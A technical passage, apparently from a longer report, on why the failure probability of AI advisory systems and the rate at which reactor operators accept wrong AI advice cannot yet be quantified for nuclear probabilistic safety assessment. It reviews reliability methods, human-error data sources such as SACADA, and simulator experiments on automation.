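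Accuracy also treats all errors alike. If 1% of the cases in a test set are leaks, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate but misses every leak. Developers therefore often report recall, the share of real leaks that the system flags, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real. Recall is more useful for a PSA when the dangerous error is a missed warning, but it too depends on which leaks are in the test set.

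A model can also score well for the wrong reason. Adelard gives the example of a system that is meant to find abnormalities in X-ray images but learns to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive cases. It would do well on test images from the same collection and badly on images from elsewhere.

An analyst also cannot simply use the confidence score that some systems attach to each answer to estimate the failure probability. Adelard found little evidence that these scores match the probability that an answer is right, and advises against relying on them in operation.

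### A method that divides the inputs into cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, set out a way to calculate the probability that a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, gets the next random input wrong. They divide the possible inputs into small cells. If pᵢ is the probability that a real input falls in cell i, and eᵢ is the probability of an error there, then:

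P(error) = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

This is the same sum as in the gauge example, but with thousands of cells instead of three. Their simplest demonstration uses points on a square, each belonging to one of two classes, and has four steps:

1. Divide the square into cells smaller than the distance that separates points of different classes. Dong and colleagues estimated this distance from the data and used a grid of 250 × 250 cells.
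2. Estimate the operational profile by smoothing the density of the collected points, which gives a probability for each cell.
3. Find the correct class for each cell, then feed the classifier random points from the cell and count its errors. If the cell contains labelled data, the label gives the correct class. If it contains conflicting labels, they assume the classifier is always wrong there. If it contains no data, they take the class that the classifier itself predicts most often.
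4. Multiply each cell's error probability by its share of the operational profile, add up the results and calculate the uncertainty of the total.

The method depends on seven assumptions. Three are about the cells: the separating distance exists and can be found from the data, each sufficiently small cell has only one correct class, and inputs are spread evenly within a cell. Another is that the collected data match the operational profile. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption often fails, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples for every category, including those that are rare in practice.

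They also assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell, which justifies using its predictions as votes on the correct class where there are no data. The two remaining assumptions simplify the statistics by treating all the cell estimates as independent and, for large problems, by ignoring every source of uncertainty except the choice of which cells to test.

Their results for three artificial data sets were:

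| Data set | Error on test data | Average error across cells | Estimate weighted by operational profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First demonstration | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

In the first demonstration, weighting by the operational profile raised the estimate from 0.0030 to 0.0049 because many real inputs fell near the border between the classes, where the classifier made most of its mistakes.

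The gap between the weighted estimates and the test errors is harder to accept. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the classifiers' robustness to small changes in their inputs. But if the test points come from the operational profile, the test error directly estimates the same probability, and for the sparse data it is almost ten times the weighted estimate. One likely cause is the vote that picks the class in cells without data, which are more common when data are sparse. If the classifier is consistently wrong throughout such a cell, the vote picks the wrong class and the method counts every error there as a correct answer.

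The upper confidence bounds also look too low. For the first demonstration, Dong and colleagues give 0.004899, barely above the estimate of 0.004891. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but this bound matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the figure they list as the variance. If that figure is the variance, the bound should be about 0.0088.

With images, the number of cells becomes unmanageable. Dong and colleagues studied a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. They compressed each image from almost 200,000 values to eight, estimated the operational profile from the compressed data and tested only a sample of cells. They then placed misclassification in a fault tree for the vehicle coming too close to the equipment it was inspecting, which is how a PSA would use w.

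Dong and colleagues also measured the effect of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs to make it less sensitive to small changes. This reduced the estimated error probability for the underwater vehicle. For a ground vehicle that reads traffic signs, it cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a loss this large can make the system less reliable overall.

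A control-room system would have the same problem of scale. Dividing just 20 plant signals into ten ranges each gives 10²⁰ cells. Compressing the signals would help only if it preserved the difference between a true reading and a faulty one, since the right advice may depend on that difference.

A more practical version might use whole scenarios as cells, such as "loss of feedwater with one faulty level gauge". The PSA already contains frequencies for many initiating events and equipment faults, so it could supply much of the operational profile. Testers could then run the scenarios on a simulator and apply the 3/n bound to each one separately. For a scenario that makes up 5% of demands, 60 failure-free runs would cap its contribution to w at about 0.0025. If nobody can test a scenario that makes up 1% of demands, the analyst can assume the advice is always wrong in that scenario and add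 0.01 to w.

With large cells, one scenario can contain both easy and hard cases, so the test runs would have to sample the variation within it realistically. The profile would still omit scenarios that nobody has thought of.

### How PSAs treat ordinary software

Software without AI has the same shortage of failure data, and PSAs include it anyway. In *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023), six organisations independently modelled the same fictional plant after a loss of main feedwater. They concentrated on the digital instrumentation and control (I&C) of the protection system, which shuts down the reactor and starts the safety systems.

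All six started from the same software failure probabilities: 0.0001 per demand for the application software, which contains the safety logic, and 0.00001 for the operating system. The participants chose values they considered reasonable rather than measuring them, and they adjusted some of the study's parameters to suit the simplified plant. Porthin and colleagues describe the parameters for digital systems as inevitably very uncertain. Older analog equipment gave analysts a firmer basis because it had a longer operating record and changed less often.

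The teams used the same values but applied them differently. Five organisations applied the full probability to each software module, while the Czech team divided it among the modules. Most assumed that a software fault would disable all the redundant copies at once, but the German team assumed that this would happen in only a small fraction of cases. As a result, the teams' models gave different probabilities that the application software would fail together in all the voting units, which compare signals from the redundant channels and decide whether to act. The probability was 0.0001 in four models, 0.00005 in the Czech one and 0.0000042 in the German one, so the highest value was about 24 times the lowest.

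The effect on the final result was modest. Core damage frequencies ranged from 6.3 to 7.8 per 100,000 reactor years, mostly because the participants treated hardware differently. But when they raised the software failure probabilities to 0.001 or more, software dominated the results in most of the models. Assuming that the protection system's two subsystems could not fail from a common cause made the estimated probability of the shutdown signal failing roughly a thousand times lower.

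Porthin and colleagues also found that the amount of detail in a model had little effect on its results. One model had 64 basic events and another had 5,857, yet models with matching assumptions gave nearly the same results. This agreement shows that the teams calculated correctly, but it is not evidence for the failure probability of 0.0001 they all started from, which would take about 30,000 failure-free demands to demonstrate.

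INL, the Idaho laboratory that developed SPAR-H, has been working since 2019 on a framework for digital control systems that includes tools to quantify common-cause failures. Even if this work produces better values for conventional software, an analyst could not simply reuse them for AI. Regulators accept conventional software partly because of how engineers build it. In Britain, as Adelard explains, the case for a computer-based safety system combines evidence of excellent work at every stage of production with an independent assessment of the finished system.

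Both parts are weaker for AI. There is little settled good practice to follow, and careful development doesn't remove faults in the same way, because the model's behaviour comes from training data rather than from a design that a reviewer can inspect. Independent assessors can still check the surrounding code, but they have to rely mostly on testing to assess the trained model.

### What regulators and researchers have said

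The 2024 paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC states that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". It adds that this makes it hard to trust an AI component to perform a function with any level of integrity, and suggests relying on the rest of the system instead, for example by using conventional equipment to limit what the AI can do. The paper is not formal guidance and, according to its disclaimer, sets no requirements.

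The statement is too strong if taken literally, because Dong and colleagues had published a method three years earlier. But it fairly describes what a regulator could accept, because the method's assumptions are hard to verify even for simple images and its estimates can be far below the error on test data.

The same paper considers an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions in the control room. No standard specifically covers such a system, so the regulators would expect the organization running the plant to apply the existing standards for control rooms and software, identify what those standards leave out, and find ways to manage the remaining risk.

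Later work has not filled the gap. Adelard's report, completed in March 2026, concludes that AI components cannot currently be shown to be as reliable as conventional technology is expected to be. This claim is narrower than the regulators' because it leaves open the possibility of demonstrating modest reliability, which might be enough for advice that operators can check. Adelard lists the definition of AI failure and the limits of testing among the subjects that need research.

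None of the projects on the NRC's web page, last reviewed in November 2026, aims to produce a failure probability for AI. In an assessment published in October 2024, NRC staff examined the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas needed clarification. The agency is also working with French and German organisations on software that analyses written reports of plant events. A literature review from the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2025) found that poor data and opaque methods still hinder general acceptance, and that there is little guidance on which method to use.

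Outside the nuclear industry, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapted probabilistic risk assessment to general-purpose AI. Assessors use their framework to identify possible harms and place the likelihood and severity of each in a band. Bands can help rank risks, but the formula for AI advice needs a value for w. A band from 0.01 to 0.1, for instance, would include both systems that improve the crew's performance in the earlier example and systems that worsen it.

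Guidance in the engineering magazine Operations Engineer recommends that, where a failure could have significant consequences, the AI component's failure probability be set to 1 instead of estimated until better techniques are available. This is a sensible way to check whether the rest of a plant could cope with a failed AI system, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to give operators an advisory system. With w = 1 and the earlier values of f and h, the crew fails on 31% of demands, compared with 1% without AI, so the calculation would rule out any advisory system, however good.

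## Why operators' reliance on wrong AI advice has no established value

Wrong-advice acceptance, f, is the probability of a human error, but the data behind ordinary human error probabilities (HEPs) are not a good source for estimating it. Researchers have been collecting those data for more than forty years, and the largest collections contain thousands of results from licensed crews. However, the studies examined how crews handle alarms, gauges and procedures, and a crew that receives wrong advice from software faces a different problem.

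### Where ordinary HEPs come from

The oldest source still in wide use is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Its 1983 manual, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, lists human error probabilities (HEPs) for small tasks such as reading a gauge or choosing a switch. Each HEP has an error factor that sets the width of its uncertainty range. For example, a median HEP of 0.003 with an error factor of 3 has a 90% range from 0.001 to 0.009. Few records from nuclear plants were available, so the handbook relies heavily on its authors' judgement and on data from similar tasks elsewhere.

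The NRC later tried to learn more from reports of real events, using a database called HERA (Human Event Repository and Analysis). Chang and Franklin (2018), in *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates*, explain why it produced no HEPs. Specialists had to reconstruct what the operators did from reports that contained little about it, and they finished about one event a month. HERA held about 20 events when the work stopped in 2011. The specialists had also chosen only events with significant human performance problems, so nobody could tell how many crews had handled the same conditions successfully.

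The NRC then turned to simulator training, where instructors see the successes as well as the failures. SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization and Debriefing Application) is software that instructors use to plan and score training sessions. The South Texas Project plant has used it since 2012, and an NRC presentation also lists Taiwan Power Company and the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi as participants.

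Each SACADA data point is one crew's result on one training objective, such as detecting the loss of emergency cooling water after a pump fails. Before the session, instructors describe the conditions, including the workload, the time pressure and the state of the alarm panel. Afterwards they record whether the crew performed satisfactorily. In the NRC's public data, each row lists one set of conditions, the number of unsatisfactory results and the number of trials.

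The database grew from about 7,000 data points in 2015 to about 25,000 in 2018. By March 2018, instructors had marked 209 of 26,153 results (0.8%) as unsatisfactory. But these results covered 2,155 objectives, with an average of 12 crews each, and more than 2,000 of the objectives had no failures. An analyst who wants the HEP for one task under one set of conditions may therefore find a dozen trials and no errors. Chang and Franklin call this a key weakness of taking HEPs directly from the database. Plants take part voluntarily, and the NRC acknowledges that fewer plants would mean fewer data points.

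South Korea's HuREX (Human Reliability Data Extraction) also uses data from full-scope simulators, including digital ones. Researchers divide emergency procedures into small tasks and count the errors on each. The research simulator at Halden in Norway has far fewer sessions, but experimenters there can design a scenario around a particular question. Halden has also given the NRC data on how long crews take to respond, according to *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024).

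IDHEAS-DATA, the evidence behind the IDHEAS-ECA method, combines many of these sources. In the draft version, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021) sorted data from nuclear plants, simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement into 27 tables. Twenty tables cover the effects of individual performance-shaping factors (PSFs), and the other seven cover the lowest HEPs, combinations of PSFs, response times, dependency, recovery from errors and the main causes of failure. The NRC released the final version, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January 2025 and *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025) that July.

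### How strong the evidence is

According to *Performance Shaping Factors*, the standard PSFs have "decades of empirical grounding". Xing and colleagues, however, argue that many of the older methods lacked a strong data basis, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions.

Both can be right, because showing that a factor causes errors is easier than measuring how many it causes. Time pressure and poor procedures almost certainly make mistakes more likely, but there is much less evidence that an incomplete procedure makes a wrong diagnosis 20 times as likely, as SPAR-H assumes, rather than 5 or 50 times.

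In 2015, NRC staff used the SACADA data to test a common expectation that as adverse PSFs accumulate, the HEP rises slowly, then steeply past a threshold, then slowly again. Chang and Franklin report that this pattern did not appear. Chang adds that preliminary comparisons between simulator data and other sources, such as maintenance records, show differences too large to ignore, and that their causes need more analysis.

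The shortage of data has been a complaint for at least two decades. NEA's *Establishing the Appropriate Attributes in Current Human Reliability Assessment Techniques* (2015) reports that one of the agency's working groups named it as a significant challenge in 2004. Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, still cites a lack of validated models and data.

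Two large studies between 2007 and 2011 compared how real crews performed in simulated accidents with what teams of analysts predicted using various human reliability analysis (HRA) methods. The international study took place at Halden with up to 14 crews, and the US study used a plant's training simulator and only four crews.

The methods were better at distinguishing hard actions from easy ones than at estimating HEPs, and they tended to underestimate HEPs for the hardest actions. Predictions for the same action differed between methods and between teams using the same method. Xing and Chang (2018), in *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data*, attribute this partly to the weak data. They also point out that analysts can interpret the same behaviour differently when a method has no explicit model of why people make errors.

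These comparisons could expose a badly optimistic prediction but could not confirm a low HEP. If all four crews in a study succeed, the true HEP could still be as high as 53%.

### What the records leave out

*Human Reliability Analysis* states that no data exist on human error rates with language-model advisers in nuclear settings. Even fully digital control rooms are a recent concern for HRA. The NRC needed error data from such control rooms to update IDHEAS-ECA, so it asked Idaho National Laboratory to re-examine earlier studies.

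To estimate f from a training simulator with an AI advisory system, instructors would have to record what the system recommended, whether it was right and whether the crew acted on it. Recording only whether each crew completed its task would not be enough. With the HEP without AI (h) at 0.01 and correct-advice rejection (r) at 0.1, as in the earlier example, a 1.6% failure rate would fit equally well with a system that is wrong on 5% of demands and crews who follow wrong advice 30% of the time, or a system that is wrong on 14% of demands and crews who follow wrong advice 10% of the time.

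Event reports would have the same flaw as HERA. A crew that follows wrong advice may cause an event that the plant has to report, but a crew that rejects it usually has nothing to report. If 100 crews receive wrong advice and 10 follow it, f is 0.1, but the reports could include all 10 of those crews and none of the 90 that rejected the advice.

Wrong advice would be too rare during normal operation for a plant to estimate f by logging every recommendation. If f is around 0.3, it takes about 80 instances of wrong advice to estimate it to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. If advice is wrong on 1% of demands, collecting those instances would take about 8,000 demands, or 22 years at one a day, and it would take longer with a more reliable system.

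### What 20 crews can show

A simulator experiment avoids the wait because the experimenter decides when the advice is wrong, but finding enough licensed crews is difficult. Suppose 20 crews each receive one wrong recommendation and all reject it. The zero-failure formula used earlier for software tests gives a 95% upper bound on f of 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%.

| Crews tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the error probability |
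| --- | --- |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A bound of 14% is of little use for an ordinary HEP, which an analyst might already expect to be below 1%. It is more useful for f, which could be almost anything. If h = 0.01, r = 0.1 and f is at most 0.14, the AI prevents more failures than it causes as long as it is wrong on less than about 6% of demands.

If crews follow the advice in 6 of 20 cases, the estimate of f is 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.54. The break-even AI error probability could then be anywhere from 1.6% to 7%, so the experiment would not show whether crews are better off with a system that is wrong on 3% of demands.

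Giving each crew several wrong recommendations would add less information than the number of results suggests. Five each for 20 crews would produce 100 results, but a crew that trusts the system once is likely to trust it again. If the correlation between results from the same crew is 0.5, the 100 results carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, because 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 33. If no crew accepted any of the wrong advice, the upper bound on f would then be roughly 9%, rather than the 3% that 100 independent results would give. A crew that notices the first error will also be warier afterwards, so its later trials would measure its reliance on a system it has already seen fail.

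Small studies can still show why crews fail. Chang describes a SACADA scenario in which one crew out of 14 did not notice that a cooling pump had stopped. This result is of little use for estimating the HEP, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 34%. But the instructors recorded that no other alarms were lit, that noticing the alarm depended on the crew's own alertness rather than a procedure, and that the crew lacked a "questioning attitude". Similar notes on AI advice could distinguish crews who misread the gauges from crews who did not check them.

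Analysts would also have to decide how far the results apply outside the simulator. Chang and Franklin list stress, crew composition and success criteria among the differences to allow for when estimating HEPs for real events from simulator data. For f, even the direction of the correction is uncertain. Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, which may make them check advice more carefully, but they also know that no real reactor is at risk, which may have the opposite effect.

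### Why f changes over time

An HEP also depends on conditions, but an analyst can usually describe them in advance. In SACADA, one description of the conditions normally applies to every crew that runs the scenario. Reliance on an AI system also depends on each crew's history with it, including how long they have used it, how often they have seen it fail and what they learned about it in training. Two crews with the same gauges, procedures and wrong recommendation could therefore have quite different values of f.

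The system's track record may matter most. Stein cites evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear work that highly accurate systems lead experts to do less checking of their own and make them less likely to notice when the automation fails. If so, f tends to rise as the AI error probability, w, falls, and an analyst cannot change one without changing the other.

Suppose developers reduce w from 0.05 to 0.01. If f stays at 0.3, the probability of failure from following wrong advice, w·f, falls from 0.015 to 0.003. But if years of good advice raise f to 0.6, w·f falls only to 0.006. Crews' errors from following wrong advice then drop by 60%, although the software's errors drop by 80%. A measurement of f made with the old version would miss the rise in f, as would an experiment in which half of the advice was wrong.

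Trust can also fall suddenly after one obvious error, which lowers f but raises r. An update that fixes the fault would not immediately restore the crew's confidence.

Operators who know a system well may learn where it tends to go wrong, but they may also get out of practice at working without it. Bye asks whether a generation that has only ever monitored and reviewed will still be able to step in. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human factors psychologists at the NRC, expect advanced reactors to have long periods of low engagement followed by sudden surges in mental demand. They also warn that operators may lose manual skills they seldom use. An operator who can no longer diagnose the plant unaided would struggle to check a diagnosis from software. This loss of skill would raise both f and h, and an HEP measured before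 the plant installed the AI would be too low.

Training could keep f down. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", giving operators good and bad advice in random sequences to keep them active. This could easily do more harm than good in a working control room. Suppose the system is wrong on 1% of demands and planted errors bring the total to 5%. Even if the practice cut f from 0.3 to 0.1, w·f would rise from 0.003 to 0.005, unless the software revealed each planted error before anyone acted on it. In a training simulator, planted errors would endanger nobody, and instructors could log every response. They would need to include plenty of correct advice and record r as well, because crews could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting all advice.

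### The NRC's research on remote and autonomous operation

New reactor designs make these questions more pressing because in many of them operators mainly supervise automation, sometimes from another site. NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) include letters on remote operation, published in April, and autonomous operation, published in May. As of late August, the agency had not set a date for another on function allocation, the division of work between people and machines.

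According to Morrow and Hughes Green, the letter on remote operation identifies the main human factors challenges, and the letter on autonomous operation defines the basic terms and considers how greater autonomy affects the need for review guidance. Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, a joint report with the NRC, surveys the expected designs for the same purpose. Work still under way covers function allocation, remote and multi-unit operation, changes to important human actions, and how autonomous systems change people's roles.

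Most of this research is meant to help the NRC review designs. A reviewer can judge whether a display makes an automated system's intentions clear without knowing f, but an analyst needs f to quantify the crew's response. The research priorities that Morrow and Hughes Green describe do not include measuring how often misplaced trust in automation causes errors.

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026) notes that people often cite automation and passive safety features as reasons why small reactors will need fewer operators. No reliable operating data yet support that assumption. If a plant does employ fewer operators, fewer people will be in the control room to notice that the AI is wrong.

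## What control-room experiments have measured

To measure wrong-advice acceptance, f, researchers have to give people some wrong advice and count how often they act on it. Two NRC simulator experiments included wrong automated output, but the participants were university students and the published results omit how often they acted on it. A European team tested real AI advice in a simulated chemical plant but treated all the advice as correct, so their study cannot be used to estimate f.

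### Consent and exception in a simulated reactor

*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, reports the sixth and seventh experiments in an NRC programme on how people perform control-room tasks. Each participant played a reactor operator in a crew of three, and researchers played the other two members from a script. The crew worked through an emergency procedure for a loss of all AC power, which the researchers had adapted for the experiment. A separate screen displayed each step, and automation helped with it.

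In a checking step, participants found a valve or an instrument and confirmed its state. In a detection step, they watched a gauge for a change, and in a response step, they found a control and opened or shut it. Throughout the run, they also had to watch 12 other gauges without help from the automation and tap any that fell below 20%.

NRC guidance lists five levels of automation, from fully manual to fully autonomous. Experiment 6 compared two intermediate levels: management by consent, in which the automation acts only if the operator approves, and management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator objects within a set time. An AI advisory system is closer to management by consent, because the operator makes the decision. Under management by exception, an operator who does nothing accepts the output, so f would include every error the operator didn't notice in time.

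Forty-five students with no nuclear experience took part, and most completed one run at each level. Each run had 25 steps: 17 checking, four detection and four response. The automation gave a wrong result on two of the checking steps. Participants knew that it was highly reliable but not perfect.

| Measure in experiment 6 | Consent | Exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average reaction time (seconds) | 8.76 | 7.31 |
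| Time pressure (0–100) | 19.1 | 28.1 |
| Overall workload (0–100; difference not significant) | 22.2 | 25.4 |
| Workload of checking steps (1–5) | 1.41 | 1.76 |
| Workload of detection steps (1–5) | 1.59 | 1.51 |

Participants reacted faster under management by exception, where the automation proceeds unless the operator objects, but they felt more time pressure. Watkins and colleagues suggest that keeping track of the time left to object added to the workload. Some of the brain and heart recordings also pointed to a higher workload at this level of automation, though workload was low at both levels.

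Trust scores averaged in the mid-50s at both levels, on a scale from 12 to 84. Watkins and colleagues conclude that participants trusted the automation less than its reliability warranted, but nobody has established which questionnaire score corresponds to which error rate. The automation was also wrong on 8% of steps, well above the break-even rate of 2.9% in the earlier example.

Watkins and colleagues measured performance in experiment 6 only as reaction time, so the results contain neither f nor the rate of correct-advice rejection, r. Each run included two wrong results, which gave up to 180 chances to see whether a participant would accept one. The faster reactions could even be a bad sign, since someone who approves a result without looking at the valve will finish sooner.

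### How experiment 7 scored "automation dependence"

Experiment 7 had 31 students and used management by consent throughout. The researchers added 20 power-change steps, in which the automation proposed a rate for changing the plant's output. Participants had to approve rates below 50 megawatts per minute and reject higher ones. To vary the workload, the researchers had the display highlight the exact control participants had to find in the low-workload run, and a larger area around it in the high-workload run.

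The automation was wrong on six of the 45 steps in each run. For example, it might report that a valve was shut when it was open, or propose a rate above the limit. Participants knew it would occasionally be wrong, and they used "true" and "false" buttons to approve or reject its output.

Watkins and colleagues define automation dependence as the percentage of steps on which the participant followed the automation's recommendation. Calculated only for the steps with wrong output, that percentage would be f. But their formula for checking steps measures something else:

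dependence = (correct hits + correct rejections) / 17

The dependence score counts both correct hits (agreeing with a right result) and correct rejections (refusing a wrong one). Refusing a wrong recommendation therefore raises the score, even though it is the opposite of following the recommendation. A participant who approved all 17 results, including the two wrong ones, would score 15/17, or 88%, while one who caught both errors and approved the rest would score 100%. The formula for power-change steps has the same flaw. For both tasks, "dependence" actually measures accuracy, and the published percentages for dependence and accuracy are identical.

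| Task | Steps (wrong outputs) | Accuracy, low / high workload | "Dependence", low / high workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking | 17 (2) | 95.7% / 93.1% | 95.7% / 93.1% |
| Power change | 20 (2) | 98.5% / 96.2% | 98.5% / 96.2% |
| Response | 4 (1) | 93.1% / 91.4% | 78.5% / 69.7% |
| Detection | 4 (1) | 81.0% / 85.3% | 41.4% / 51.7% |

For response and detection steps, the score includes only correct answers that participants gave through the procedure screen, where the automation's result appeared, not those they gave directly on the control panel. Watkins and colleagues find it paradoxical that participants depended least on the automation in detection, the task with the lowest accuracy. The timing may explain this, because the automation gave its result only after five minutes of monitoring and another ten seconds of delay. A participant who spotted the change earlier and tapped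 the gauge was therefore counted as not depending on the automation.

Watkins and colleagues suggest that human reliability analysis (HRA) could treat automation dependence as a performance-shaping factor that varies by task. Using these scores for that purpose could cause large errors. For example, participants earned the average score of 94% for checking steps partly by rejecting wrong output. If an analyst used that score as f, with w = 0.05, h = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the HEP would be 0.048, three times the value with f = 0.3.

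The accuracy figures limit how large f and r could have been. In the low-workload run, participants averaged 0.72 errors on the 17 checking steps. If they erred only by accepting the two wrong results, f was 0.72 / 2 = 0.36. If they erred only by rejecting the 15 right results, f was zero and r was 0.72 / 15 = 0.05.

| Task and workload | Highest possible f | Highest possible r |
| --- | --- | --- |
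| Checking, low | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Checking, high | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Power change, low | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Power change, high | 0.38 | 0.04 |

These are limits on the averages for the 29 participants in the accuracy analysis, not confidence bounds for people in general. The advice was also easy to check, since a participant could catch a wrong result by looking at one valve or comparing one number with 50. Checking a diagnosis of a reactor accident means weighing many readings against each other, so f could be much higher for such diagnoses.

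The NRC may be able to calculate f from records it already has. Watkins and colleagues must have counted separately how often participants accepted wrong output, because they report how those counts correlate with answers to trust questionnaires. In the low-workload run, participants who expected automation to perform almost perfectly were more likely to approve unsafe power changes (a correlation of 0.47). That correlation disappeared in the high-workload run, and it is one of 180 in the table, of which about nine would look significant by chance.

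The two runs contained 348 wrong outputs for the same 29 participants. Even a count of how many they accepted in each task would be more useful for a PSA than the dependence scores. The same count for experiment 6 would show whether people let more errors through when the automation needs no approval.

The students noticed only 58% of the low readings on the 12 extra gauges, although they rated their overall workload at about 17 out of 100. This result is somewhat relevant to errors of omission, but there was no comparison group without automation, so the misses may have been unrelated to automation. The students took part for course credit and may have cared less about the extra gauges.

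It is also uncertain how far the results apply to licensed crews. In earlier experiments in the programme, students and former operators reported similar workloads on simple, rule-based steps, after the researchers had cut the number of controls on the students' panels by 43%. The programme has not compared the two groups' trust in automation. Licensed operators know which valve positions make sense in a given accident, which should help them catch errors, but years of using a reliable system might make them check less.

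In a real control room, a crew that accepts wrong advice may see temperatures or pressures respond badly and reverse the action. The simulator also lacked this safeguard, because the researchers had removed its physical model of the plant to make every run the same.

### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

The closest experiment with an actual AI advisory system used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe its design. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, along with some more experienced engineers and academics. The researchers divided them into four groups:

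- Group 1 had procedures on paper and alarms in a single colour.
- Group 2 had the same paper procedures, but with alarms coloured by priority.
- Group 3 had coloured alarms and procedures on a screen.
- Group 4 had everything that group 3 had, plus the AI.

After up to 45 minutes of training, each participant handled three faults alone, in runs of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust a nitrogen valve by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, so the participant had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. The third fault set off a flood of alarms and could have overheated the reactor.

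The AI combined a probabilistic model of the plant with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions work. It could identify the cause of a fault before the first alarm sounded. It then displayed a short list of steps and an exact setting for the control, and the participant decided whether to follow them.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared participants who had the AI with those who had only on-screen procedures. They report 47 participants in total, but their group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48. Participants with the AI reacted sooner, brought the plant back to normal faster and set off fewer alarms. Their control actions matched the written procedures more closely, and they reported a lower workload. Abbas and colleagues present these differences as a chart of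 rescaled scores without group averages, so an analyst cannot convert them into error rates.

The consequences for the plant, which matter most for a PSA, were nearly the same in both groups. They ranged from a safe recovery to a shutdown or an overheated reactor. A faster recovery lowers the HEP only if some crews would otherwise have run out of time.

The AI group's accuracy fell during the alarm flood, and its workload rose. The recommended cooling setting kept changing, and participants struggled to follow it precisely. The formula for AI advice leaves out this kind of failure.

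The evidence on situational awareness, meaning how well participants understood what was happening in the plant, is contradictory. Abbas and colleagues report in the abstract that awareness rose with the AI, but in the results that it fell. Two features of the method make it hard to tell which is right. The researchers questioned participants about the plant during each run, but they started earlier with the AI group and asked it some different questions, such as what the AI's suggestion was about. The formula that Abbas and colleagues print for a second awareness scale also omits a term that appears in the companion paper by Amazu and colleagues. If they used the formula as printed, a lower score on that scale would mean better awareness.

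The study cannot provide f because Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommendations as optimal. It does contain some evidence related to r. The researchers measured the gap between the recommended control setting and the one each participant chose, and larger gaps went with slower recovery. But the gap is not a rejection rate, because a participant who ignored the advice and one who tried to follow it but fell behind could both have a large gap.

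### Why many participants used the written procedures

Many participants in the AI group followed the on-screen procedures instead of the AI's suggestions, according to Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. They don't say how many, but they describe several reasons:

- Participants preferred a familiar format. Some turned to the AI only when they realised that they had no time to work through the full procedure.
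- The AI's steps largely repeated the procedure. Participants who tried to follow both sometimes became confused or thought that the two conflicted, and then stopped using the AI.
- Several participants did not notice a suggestion immediately.
- Participants could not tell whether their actions were working. Before the researchers added a button for acknowledging suggestions, some became frustrated and went back to the procedures.

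Only the first reason has much to do with trust. The others are mostly problems with the display, which a better design might fix without making the AI more accurate. An r measured with this display would therefore apply only to similar displays.

Abbas and colleagues examined eye-tracking data from six of the participants more closely and found that some looked almost entirely at the AI's suggestions, while others used only the procedures or compared the two. The participant with the most industry experience relied on the procedures, and the one with the least relied on the AI. If this pattern holds more widely, experiments with students would overestimate how often licensed operators follow AI advice, but six people are far too few to establish it.

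One of the six ignored the AI and failed the task, yet gave the AI a higher trust score than a participant who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the participant realised afterwards that following the advice would have worked better. Trust questionnaires completed after a run may therefore reflect how the run went rather than how much participants relied on the AI.

If operators often ignore correct advice, the AI helps less. With the earlier values of h = 0.01, f = 0.3 and w = 0.01, raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the HEP with AI from 0.004 to 0.008, only slightly better than having no AI. The break-even w falls from 2.9% to 1.7%. This calculation assumes that people who ignore the advice do as well as they would without it, but in the chemical-plant experiment, some did worse because they tried to reconcile two sets of instructions.

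Amazu and colleagues recommend that control rooms not show AI suggestions immediately, so that operators form their own judgement first and consult the AI if they need it. This could lower f, because an operator who already has a diagnosis can more easily notice that the AI's is wrong. The delay would also use up some of the time the AI saves. The experiment did not include a group with delayed suggestions, so the recommendation remains untested.

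### Other nuclear experiments on automation

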